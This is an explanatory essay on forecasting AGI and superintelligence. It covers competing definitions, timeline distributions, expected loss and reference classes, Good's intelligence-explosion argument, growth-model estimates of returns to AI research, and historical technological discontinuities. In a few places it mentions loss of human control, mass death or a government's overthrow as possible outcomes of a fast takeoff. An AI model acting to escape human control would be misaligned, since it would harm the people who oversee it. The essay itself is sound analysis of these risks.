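# AGI and superintelligence as low-probability, high-impact transitions: the arguments and the difficulty of forecasting them

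## AGI, superintelligence and what makes an event low-probability and high-impact

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people at most economically valuable or cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive domains. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener were already writing about the social effects of intelligent machines around 1950, but companies now take the prospect more seriously. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), describes human-level AGI as having moved within a decade from far-fetched speculation to a concrete goal for many of the largest AI organisations.

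A low-probability, high-impact event is one that people judge unlikely within a stated period, but that may still deserve preparation because its consequences would be so large. Writers on AGI have often used this label, but it means little unless they specify the event, the date and whose probability estimate they are using.

### Definitions, and how they move the date

AGI has no settled meaning. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) cites a two-decade-old survey that collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence. It also describes a 2023 dispute over a research team's report of "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. The two sides largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted as AGI, so more capability would not have settled the argument. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, thinks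 some commercial models have already reached a kind of AGI. Her example is the company's model Claude, which she says codes about as well as its top engineers. The paper adds that many definitions come from the companies that build the models, which makes a common standard less likely.

The RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions of AGI. OpenAI's charter refers to "most economically valuable work", which leaves open how much "most" is and which tasks count. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a psychological standard based on the abilities of a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains. By that standard, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with long-term memory among the worst gaps. A system can therefore do a good deal of paid work and still be far from AGI as Hendrycks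 and colleagues define it.

Forecasters need definitions they can check, and theirs are stricter. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) requires a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sets a still higher bar with what it calls top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is better than the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

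The choice of definition can shift a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers, was 2047. The median for the full automation of labour, which concerned whole occupations instead of tasks, was 69 years later, in 2116. Machines that did every task better and more cheaply could presumably fill every occupation as well, so much of the gap probably comes from the wording. Sarma and colleagues list the gap among the survey's framing effects.

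It can also be unclear which stage a forecaster is dating. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it; when it is deployed in widely used products; and when productivity, labour markets or security measurably change. In their example, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

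Definitions of "superintelligence" vary just as much. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) cites Nick Bostrom, for whom a superintelligence is an intellect that greatly outperforms people in every field of practical importance, from creative scientific work to dealing with others. Genewein and colleagues define a superintelligent system as one more capable than large organisations of humans. By this standard, an AI that outdid every individual chemist would not qualify if it were still less capable than a pharmaceutical company with thousands of staff. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi uses the word more loosely, for a system that can fully automate AI research, even if it cannot yet do all other digital work. "Superintelligence in 2027" is a much weaker claim under his definition than under DeepMind's.

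### Arrival, takeoff and outcome

In this literature, a timeline is a probability distribution over the date when a defined AI capability arrives. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A fast takeoff might last months, and a slow one decades. The usual reason for expecting a fast takeoff is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do more of that research. An early arrival does not guarantee a fast takeoff, since AGI could arrive in 2030 and then improve slowly because experiments take time or chips run short.

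Neither the timeline nor the takeoff speed settles whether the result is a catastrophe. That leaves three probabilities, which public argument often runs together:

- the probability that AGI arrives by a given date (arrival)
- the probability that takeoff is fast, if AGI has arrived (takeoff)
- the probability that the outcome is catastrophic, if AGI has arrived and takeoff was fast (outcome).

Suppose, for illustration, that someone puts the probability of arrival by 2045 at 0.5, of a fast takeoff at 0.3 and of a catastrophic outcome at 0.1. The probability of all three is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.015, or 1.5%. Multiplying them is valid only because the takeoff and outcome figures each assume that the earlier steps have happened. The result also covers only one route to catastrophe. If a slow takeoff carried a 2% chance of catastrophe, that route would add 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.007, or 0.7%,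 for a total of 2.2%.

A person can therefore consistently give AGI even odds and consider an AI catastrophe improbable. The product is also very sensitive to its inputs, so moderate disagreements at each step can produce estimates 600 times apart. Probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.02 multiply to 0.04%, while 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 multiply to 24%.

"Low-probability" can describe arrival, takeoff or catastrophe. A sceptic who gives AGI less than a 1% chance by 2043 means arrival. An economist who expects bottlenecks to stop AI research from accelerating itself means takeoff, and may believe that AGI is close. Someone who argues for spending money to reduce a one-in-a-hundred chance of extinction means catastrophe, and the figure is usually the product of all three probabilities, not just the probability of catastrophe given arrival and takeoff.

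Some writers express different levels of confidence in the arrival of advanced AI and in its possible consequences. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) holds that AI systems are on track to automate most AI research and development within a few years. It says preliminary evidence suggests that an intelligence explosion could result, and discusses loss of human control as a possible consequence of that explosion. thezvi puts the probability of an AI that can take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but considers it unlikely, though realistic, that humanity loses control of its future that year.

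News coverage blurs the distinction between takeoff and its outcomes. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) placed a statement about each side by side. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project said that the intelligence explosion now seems likely to come in 2027. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, described a reasonable chance of mass death or a government's overthrow within six months. The magazine noted that even most people who worry about extreme risks think they are more likely to be a few years away than a few months.

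### What a median leaves out

News reports tend to reduce an AGI timeline to its median, the year by which the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. The full timeline is a cumulative distribution that gives, for each year *t*, the probability F(*t*) that AGI has arrived by the end of that year. F(*t*) never decreases, and the median is the year in which it reaches 50%. Two forecasters can share a median and still give very different probabilities for most other years.

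| | By 2030 | By 2045 | By 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 2% | 50% | 97% |
| Forecaster B | 15% | 50% | 75% |

Asked for a single date, both forecasters would say 2045. Forecaster A is fairly sure that AGI will arrive around then. Forecaster B thinks it could come very soon or take most of the century, and the 25% missing from B's last column includes the possibility that it never comes.

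A ministry that needs four years to build the capacity to respond, and puts off the work, accepts a 2% chance of being caught unprepared by 2030 on A's view and a 15% chance on B's. Few ministries would treat those as the same risk, so the early tail of the curve, its thin left-hand end, matters more to this decision than the median does. A person who gives AGI only a 40% chance of ever arriving has no median date, because their curve never reaches 50%. Survey designers get round this by asking people to assume that AGI will arrive and then give a date, which makes the answers look more certain than the beliefs behind them.

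Compound growth widens the spread of predictions. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute (the computing power available for AI, adjusted for better algorithms) grows about tenfold a year. They get this by multiplying yearly factors of 1.5 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms, then rounding down from 11.25. Over ten years, tenfold annual growth would increase effective compute by a factor of ten billion. Fivefold annual growth would increase it by a factor of about ten million, so an error of a factor of two in the annual rate changes the result about a thousandfold. Genewein and colleagues conclude that with growth like this, a mean or median prediction may not be very informative for decision-makers.

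### Expected loss and the missing base rate

Expected loss is the probability of an event multiplied by the loss if it happens. In an invented example, a 50% chance of a flood that costs $10 billion has an expected loss of $5 billion, while a 1.5% chance of a disaster that costs $1 trillion has an expected loss of $15 billion. The arithmetical case for taking low-probability, high-impact events seriously is that their expected loss can exceed that of much likelier events, even though they will very probably not happen.

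Expected loss is less useful for deciding what to do than it seems, because a planner can only change the probability or the damage. A programme that cut the probability from 1.5% to 1.3% would be worth 0.002 × $1 trillion, or $2 billion, while one that changed neither would be worth nothing, however terrible the disaster. Sarma and colleagues make a similar complaint about forecasts in general: an official who knows that an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a given policy would change that chance.

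An engineer can estimate the probability of a flood from the river's history. The share of past years in which the river overflowed is the base rate, and the set of years counted is the reference class. People can disagree about the reference class, such as whether it should include the years before a dam was built, but they have a record of past floods to work from.

AGI has no such record. One possible reference class comes from Holden Karnofsky's definition of "transformative AI" as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Two such revolutions in roughly 10,000 years is one per 5,000 years, or about a 0.5% chance in any 25-year period. But the industrial revolution was surely less likely in 5000 BC than in AD 1750, so a constant rate is a poor model even for these two revolutions. Another forecaster might place AGI among the goals that a well-funded,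 fast-moving field expects to reach within a decade. Fields miss many of those goals, but the starting figure would still be far above 0.5%. A historian of AI could instead count the past predictions of human-level machines whose dates have passed, all of them wrong, and start close to zero.

No fact settles which reference class is correct. The answer depends on which resemblances matter, and that is largely what forecasters disagree about. Sarma and colleagues therefore call AGI unprecedented and consider historical analogies to be of limited value. There is still other evidence, such as trends in computing power and investment, but turning it into a date requires a model, and experts do not agree on which model to use. A situation in which experts cannot agree on the model or the probabilities that should guide a decision is called deep uncertainty.

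### Black swans and events that people saw coming

Commentators sometimes call AGI a black swan. The term comes from Nassim Nicholas Taleb's book *The Black Swan*, where it means a rare event that has an extreme impact and seems predictable afterwards, although nobody predicted it. Europeans had assumed that all swans were white until they came across black ones in Australia in 1697. Taleb also describes a turkey whose confidence in its keeper grows with every daily meal until the day of the slaughter. The turkey's record of past days was accurate but didn't help it predict the slaughter. The farmer expected the slaughter, so whether an event is a black swan depends on the observer.

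A foreseen but unlikely event differs from a black swan because somebody has described it in advance and can estimate its probability. AGI is foreseen, though it may not be unlikely. It has a name, a literature, several competing definitions, and companies that say they aim to build it. Its arrival could still include black swans, such as an unexpected weakness in the first systems or a kind of harm that nobody has listed. Taleb recommends general resilience against events nobody has imagined. For a foreseen event, a government can also write specific plans and decide beforehand which signs should trigger them.

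The AI Futures Project may have seen a small example of a foreseen tail, an outcome that a model includes but gives a low probability. In August 2026, the most aggressive of its model-based forecasts gave a less than 4% chance that, by November, AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 or more. That November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred a speed-up of that size from a study of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The inference may be wrong, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, as Mother Jones reported.

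By late 2026, forecasts ranged from 2027 to mid-century. If nobody deliberately slows development, Lifland and colleagues expect an AI in 2027 that can take over AI research from people. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show capabilities far below those in the fast forecasts. Although these forecasts are for different events, calling the arrival of AGI "low-probability" means taking a side in the disagreement.

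## The intelligence explosion argument, from I. J. Good to growth models

The case for a fast takeoff through recursive self-improvement goes back to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good argued that such improvement would lead to an "intelligence explosion", in which progress keeps accelerating. He made the argument in a few sentences, without numbers, but economists have since turned it into a growth model with quantities that researchers can try to measure. Two estimates from 2026 put the feedback in AI research below the strength needed for acceleration to sustain itself, though they differ widely on how far below.

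### Good's argument and its missing premise

Good published the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a book chapter that is mostly about language, memory and meaning. The chapter opens with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of such a machine, so Good was recommending it. His central passage has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
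2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

The definition and the claim about design are easy to grant, and the third step follows from them, but an explosion needs a further premise, that each gain in ability makes the next gain at least as easy. Without that premise, the gains could shrink at each step. Suppose the first ultraintelligent machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, which designs one 1% better, which designs one 0.1% better, and so on forever. The total gain would never reach 12%. Good did not defend the further premise, and most of the later debate is about whether it is true.

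The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge added a claim about speed. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) forecast that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, basing the date largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He expected greater-than-human intelligence to drive much faster progress, and saw no reason why that progress would not include creating still more intelligent entities ["on a still-shorter time scale"]. He compared this to evolution. People can test ideas in their heads much faster than natural selection can test changes by letting animals live or die, and he thought superhuman minds would be faster than people by a similar margin. The thirty years ended in 2023, but *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a post by the economics blogger Noah Smith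 on Noahpinion, gives Vinge's window for the event as 2005 to 2030, which has not quite ended.

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers restated the argument as three premises: human-level AI will exist; if it does, AI somewhat above the human level will follow; and if that exists, AI far above the human level will follow. He attached the condition "absent defeaters" to each premise, to allow for disasters or a decision to stop. The step from "somewhat above" to "far above" depends on what he called a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the thesis holds, a machine 10% more intelligent than its designer can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, and the gains in the example above would not shrink. The thesis does not specify how long each generation takes, so a further assumption,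 such as Vinge's shortening time scale, is needed to show that progress accelerates in calendar time.

Chalmers's thesis is a more exact version of Good's missing premise, but the added precision is not evidence that the premise is true. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky identified the key issue as "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much further improvement a system gets by using its improved abilities to improve AI.

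The phrase "at least as easy" is also somewhat ambiguous. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) separates the work an improvement requires from the time it takes, and points out that improvements can need more and more work while progress speeds up. If the next improvement takes 50% more work than the last, but the new system works twice as fast, the improvement arrives in three-quarters of the time. An explosion can therefore occur even if AI research gets harder, as long as the researchers improve faster than the difficulty grows.

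### The feedback equation

Many recent models of the explosion start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research produces new technology. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, shows how modellers adapt it. Let *S* be the level of AI software, measured by how much AI work a fixed stock of chips can do, and let *L* be the amount of research labour. Then

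d*S*/d*t* = *k* × *L*^λ × *S*^(1−β)

where *k* is a constant. The exponent λ is the gain from more research effort. It is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β is the loss as ideas get harder to find.

Now suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips stays the same. Software that is twice as efficient lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers, so *L* is proportional to *S*. Substituting *S* for *L* and dividing both sides by *S* gives the proportional growth rate of software:

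growth rate = *k* × *S*^*a*, where *a* = λ − β

Good's missing premise is that *a* is zero or more. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, *a* is 0.2. Each time software doubles, the extra AI researchers multiply the rate of progress by 2^0.6, or 1.52, while the harder problems multiply it by 0.76. Together they make progress 1.15 times as fast, so the next doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last. If the two exponents are swapped, *a* is −0.2 and each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the three cases run as follows.

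| | *a* = 0.2 | *a* = 0 | *a* = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 12 months | 42 months |
| Time to a thousandfold gain (ten doublings) | 5.8 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| Time to a millionfold gain (twenty doublings) | 7.2 years | 20 years | 101 years |
| Time to an infinite gain | 7.7 years | never | never |

The last row is the sum of a series. When each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last, infinitely many doublings fit into 12 ÷ (1 − 0.8706) months, or about 93 months. When *a* is −0.2, the sum has no limit and there is no explosion, although software still improves a thousandfold in twenty years. Which of these happens depends on small differences in λ and β, which nobody can measure precisely.

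The endpoint at month 93 is a property of the equation. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* says that probably no one in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite, and compares the model to exponential growth, which often accurately describes the early part of a process, until some limit takes over. Chips have physical limits, and there is a limit to how much intelligence any algorithm can get from a given number of chips. Training data may also lack the information that some skills require. An explosion could stall at any of these limits, even one well short of the best possible intelligence.

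The paper's own contribution is an analysis of "generation time", the time one trip round the feedback loop takes. The equation treats improvement as continuous, but an AI company has to design, train and test each model before that model can help with the next. If every trip takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number fit into any period, so software can't improve infinitely in a finite time, however large the gain from each trip. Suppose, in the *a* = 0.2 case, that each doubling is one trip and no trip can take less than a month. The time per doubling shortens until about month 85, when software is about 260,000 times better than at the start, and after that software doubles once a month.

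Few people would be reassured if growth turned out to be a very fast exponential instead of an endless acceleration. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* makes the same point about a case with no explosion. If AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, the world would get a decade of progress every year.

The equation also measures efficiency, which is not quite what Good was writing about. A thousandfold gain in *S* means that the same chips can run a thousand times as many AI researchers of the same ability. The gain does not show whether those researchers could produce something far more intelligent than any of them. The paper treats the efficiency model as a rough lower bound, since the AI researchers could work on making their successors more intelligent as well as more efficient.

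### Estimates of the returns to AI research

The condition λ > β is equivalent to λ ÷ β > 1. Researchers usually estimate this ratio, known as the return to research and often written *r*. *The AI explosion might never happen* gives the definition used by Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, in which software doubles *r* times each time the total research input doubles. A fully automated research process accelerates if *r* is above 1 and fizzles if *r* is below 1, with each doubling slower than the last. In the worked example, *r* is 1.5 when *a* is 0.2 and 0.67 when *a* is −0.2.

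Evidence from other industries shows that ideas get harder to find. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Nicholas Bloom and co-authors showing that steady progress in fields from agriculture to semiconductors has needed ever more research effort. It reports similar findings for software and AI algorithms, citing a 2024 survey of estimation methods by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, and a 2025 report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson. Both found that existing ideas do not make new ones easier to find by enough for progress to accelerate with a constant research workforce.

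Eth and Davidson's report for Forethought, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), nevertheless concludes that an explosion is possible, because feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns if AI automates AI research. This is compatible with ideas getting harder to find. Any positive β slows progress when the number of human researchers is constant, but if the researchers are AIs whose number grows along with the software, progress slows only if β is larger than λ. So to refute Good, a critic has to show not only that ideas are getting harder to find, but that they are getting harder faster than the AI workforce grows.

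The available figures put the return to research at about 1, the boundary between explosion and fizzle. Under steady growth, this return is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, both expressed as logarithms. Cunningham and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, so that each year a developer needs a third as much computing power to reach the same capability. They assume that research effort also triples, because staff numbers at leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year and computing power slightly more than threefold. The return is then ln 3 ÷ ln 3, or exactly 1.

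Other estimates they list fall on both sides of it. Algorithmic progress is only 1.5-fold a year for small training runs in one estimate, and tenfold a year for the whole process of developing a model in another. If research effort triples each year, those figures imply returns of about 0.4 and 2.1. The estimates cover different parts of the development process, so the spread is not a confidence interval, but a forecaster can get either answer by choosing among them.

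All of these figures come from years in which people did nearly all the research. Applying them to AI researchers assumes that a unit of AI effort meets the same diminishing returns as a unit of human effort. Cunningham and colleagues make that assumption openly, because otherwise the historical record would be of no use. The model in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* also needs an initial speed-up, which cannot be estimated from the record. This is how much faster software progress becomes on the day that AI takes over the research. If returns are high but the initial speed-up is small, the explosion would take a long time to become noticeable.

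### Whether experiments hold the loop back

AI research requires experiments as well as ideas, and experiments use computing power. Several economists have objected that automating the thinking would leave the experiments as a bottleneck. AI companies do use much of their computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took up 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and final training runs only 10%.

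How much this matters depends on whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. Suppose, for illustration, that research output is 2 ÷ (1/*L* + 1/*E*), where *L* is research labour and *E* is computing power for experiments, and that both start at 1. Ten times as much labour raises output from 1 to 1.8. A hundred times as much raises it to 1.98, and no amount of labour raises it to 2. Economists call such inputs complements. If output were instead the square root of *L* × *E*, ten times the labour would raise it to 3.2 and a hundred times would raise it to 10.

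In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to find out which formula is closer to the truth by checking whether AI companies switched between researchers and computing power as their relative price changed. Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes Whitfill and Wu, call the results inconclusive. They suggest an experiment in which a company randomly assigns its teams different amounts of labour and computing power, but concede that this would be expensive. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

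A related objection draws on a 2025 argument by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that algorithmic improvements have mostly helped at large scale. If so, a new algorithm may do little until somebody has a bigger cluster of chips to use it on. In the extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues consider, better algorithms raise capability only as long as the computing power used for training keeps pace, and capability stagnates once that computing power stops growing. An automated research department could then produce years' worth of good algorithms that its company does not yet have the computing power to use.

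People who expect an explosion reply that more efficient software lets a fixed stock of chips run more experiments, though this helps less with experiments that researchers can only do at the scale of the largest models. The number of chips could also grow. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could improve chip designs and chip production too, so an explosion might still occur if the software loop alone is too weak. It says an explosion involving all three loops would very likely accelerate eventually. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, claims there is stronger evidence for the chip-production loop than for the software one. Doubling the number of chips lets a company run twice as many AI workers, whose earnings can pay for more chips.

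These replies make an explosion more likely but slower. A company can change its software in days, but new chip factories take years, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* puts the time needed to design a successor to the most advanced chip-printing technology at decades. The hardware loops also depend on permission to build. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that local opposition got at least 20 American data-centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026. The compute objection is therefore a stronger argument against a takeoff lasting months than against one lasting decades.

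### The 2026 estimates of whether the loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" in their technical work because people use it for everything from AI that helps programmers to AI that works without them. They ask instead whether AI research has reached "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing. Full automation would not guarantee this, because progress would still slow down if the returns to research were poor.

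Their test multiplies three quantities, and acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1:

- the return to research, which they set at 1
- the proportional increase in research effort from one more unit of AI capability
- the increase in capability from better algorithms, which they set at 6.5.

They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for each model that the research group Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. The figure of 6.5 means that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. They know least about the middle quantity, so they calculate how large it would have to be to meet the condition. Since 1 ÷ 6.5 is about 0.15, each additional ECI point has to raise research productivity by about 15%. At that rate, a gain of 4.5 points roughly doubles the research effort, which is the increase needed to double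 efficiency again in the same time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than its Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues then estimate how much each point has raised engineers' productivity. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, alongside Anthropic's first coding agent, studies had not shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic staff surveyed in spring 2026 reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They add that speeding up an engineer's tasks speeds up research by less, because research also needs things other than labour.

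In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a September 2026 guest post on Smith's blog, Ramez Naam was more sceptical, estimating that the loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. On Cunningham and colleagues' figures, the loop has a strength of about 0.56 and would need to be only 1.8 times stronger. The productivity figure alone could account for much of a gap that size. A METR survey of technical workers, which Cunningham and colleagues also cite, found self-reported productivity gains of 1.4 to 2 times. The table shows the results of Cunningham and colleagues' formula with those lower gains and all other inputs unchanged.

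| Productivity gain over 16 ECI points | Gain per point | Strength of the loop | How many times stronger it must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 9% | 0.56 | 1.8 |
| 2 times | 4.4% | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| 1.4 times | 2.1% | 0.14 | 7.3 |

With a gain of 1.4 times, the formula gives a figure inside Naam's range. But if the return to research is 2.1, as the tenfold estimate of algorithmic progress implied, a fourfold productivity gain puts the loop at about 1.2, which is past the threshold. That combination probably overstates the return. Research effort has also grown faster than threefold lately, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on internal coding agents had risen a hundredfold in six months. Still, changing one disputed input is enough to move the estimate for AI research from well short of the threshold to past it. In a note published by METR (2026),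 two of the paper's authors called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Naam also cites internal data from OpenAI, whose models completed research tasks without human intervention 86% of the time when the tasks would take a person less than 15 minutes. He reads a chart from Anthropic as showing that its models collaborated on or led more than 90% of research and development tasks but completed none autonomously. He expects AI to improve itself autonomously at some point but doubts that this would lead to runaway superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough.

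The OpenAI and Anthropic figures are good evidence that full automation has not arrived. They are weaker evidence about the strength of the loop, because an AI system that needs a person's help every 15 minutes could still make that person several times as productive. Diminishing returns support Naam's position better. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Noahpinion summarises, also find that each unit of AI progress has taken more resources than the last, and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

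The main reason to expect the loop to strengthen is that the 9% is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues believe that the value of a point has been rising. They compare the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which helped researchers a good deal, with the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, which hardly helped them. The latest point could therefore be above the threshold even though the average is below it. METR has since guessed that AI caused most of a measured acceleration at Anthropic. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, also cited in Smith's summary, argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which AI systems have suddenly become very good, where persistence turns up many easy results that people had missed.

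Easy results run out, however. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only the low ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe how this could produce a "growth spurt", in which the loop passes the threshold for a while and then weakens. For example, if the code that runs calculations on chips is already 50% efficient, AI can at most double its efficiency. AI might also speed up work that a computer can check automatically, such as making code run faster, but then have to wait for progress on new architectures, where checking an idea is slow and expensive.

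Such a spurt could make AI much better at AI research without making it much better at most other work. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which feed back into research, from "broad" ones, which affect the economy, and they consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term. This acceleration would probably appear first in software and mathematics. It would not be superintelligence by the definitions used here, but it might lead to it if the narrow systems discovered, for example, a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

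A measurement above the threshold would therefore be weaker evidence of an explosion than it seems. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* reaches the same conclusion mathematically, since whether growth runs away depends on the whole future course of the returns, not on their value this year. It recommends that AI companies report their generation times, which would show whether the loop is getting shorter.

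Few experts dismiss the possibility of an intelligence explosion, but that doesn't mean they expect one soon. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reports a survey in which 23 of 25 AI experts said that automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion. When METR asked in August 2025 for the probability that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, the median expert said 20%, while superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, said 8%.

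## How suddenly earlier technologies arrived and spread

Growth models cannot show how fast a takeoff would be, because the answer depends on returns to research that nobody has measured well. Another source of evidence is how often earlier technologies leapt far ahead of their own trends. The rarer such leaps have been, the stronger the case needed for expecting AGI to arrive suddenly. Some enormous leaps have occurred, but they are uncommon, and several shrink or disappear when someone measures the same technology in a different way.

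### Counting the jumps

The research group AI Impacts looked for sudden leaps in 38 technological trends, from the size of ships to the ratings of chess programs, in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which it last substantially updated in 2020. It measures a leap by how many years early the new record came:

size of jump = (new value − old value) ÷ past progress per year − years elapsed

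In AI Impacts' example, a measure that has been rising by 2 units a year stands at 600, and five years later a new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, but took only five years, so the measure has jumped 95 years ahead of its trend. A measure that stays flat for a century and then returns to its old trend does not count as a jump.

AI Impacts found 88 jumps of at least ten years of progress, 39 of which were at least 100 years. Many came in trends so patchy that a large jump was not very surprising. A researcher therefore labeled a jump "robust" only if they judged it a clear break with an established trend. Ten events produced a robust jump of more than 100 years.

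| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
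| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload | about 500 |
| YBCO, a ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

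Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one such jump. This is a loose upper bound for technology in general, because AI Impacts (2019) looked for abrupt cases. It collected about ninety suggestions, partly by offering a bounty and by searching Google for pictures of abrupt graphs. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately checked 50 technologies and found big jumps in 12. It assumed that about a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would leave 4 in 50, or 8%.

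Each trend averaged 0.001 large, robust jumps a year, or about a 2% chance of one in any twenty years. But about 14% of the progress in a trend came from such jumps. The share of progress is probably the better guide for a field that moves as quickly as AI, since twenty years of AI research may bring as much progress as a century of shipbuilding. Neither figure is the probability that AGI will arrive suddenly, because AGI is not a single measurement like the height of a tower.

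Steady progress can cause a sudden jump. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains the transatlantic flight this way. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour, so if it had been able to cross the Atlantic in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend set by ships. But a non-stop crossing needed a range of about 1,600 miles. By the time Alcock and Brown had that range, in 1919, they flew about four times as fast as the fastest liner, so sixteen years of gradual improvement showed up in the record all at once. AI could follow a similar pattern if companies can hand over whole jobs only once models pass some level of reliability. Grace adds that someone watching the speed of rockets could plausibly have predicted the jump from missiles, so sudden changes can sometimes be foreseen.

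The size of a jump also depends on what the researcher measures and which curve they fit. The first transatlantic cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend, but warships had been growing along a steeper curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. The *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. Ships then stopped following the curve, and on many measures nobody built a larger one for forty years.

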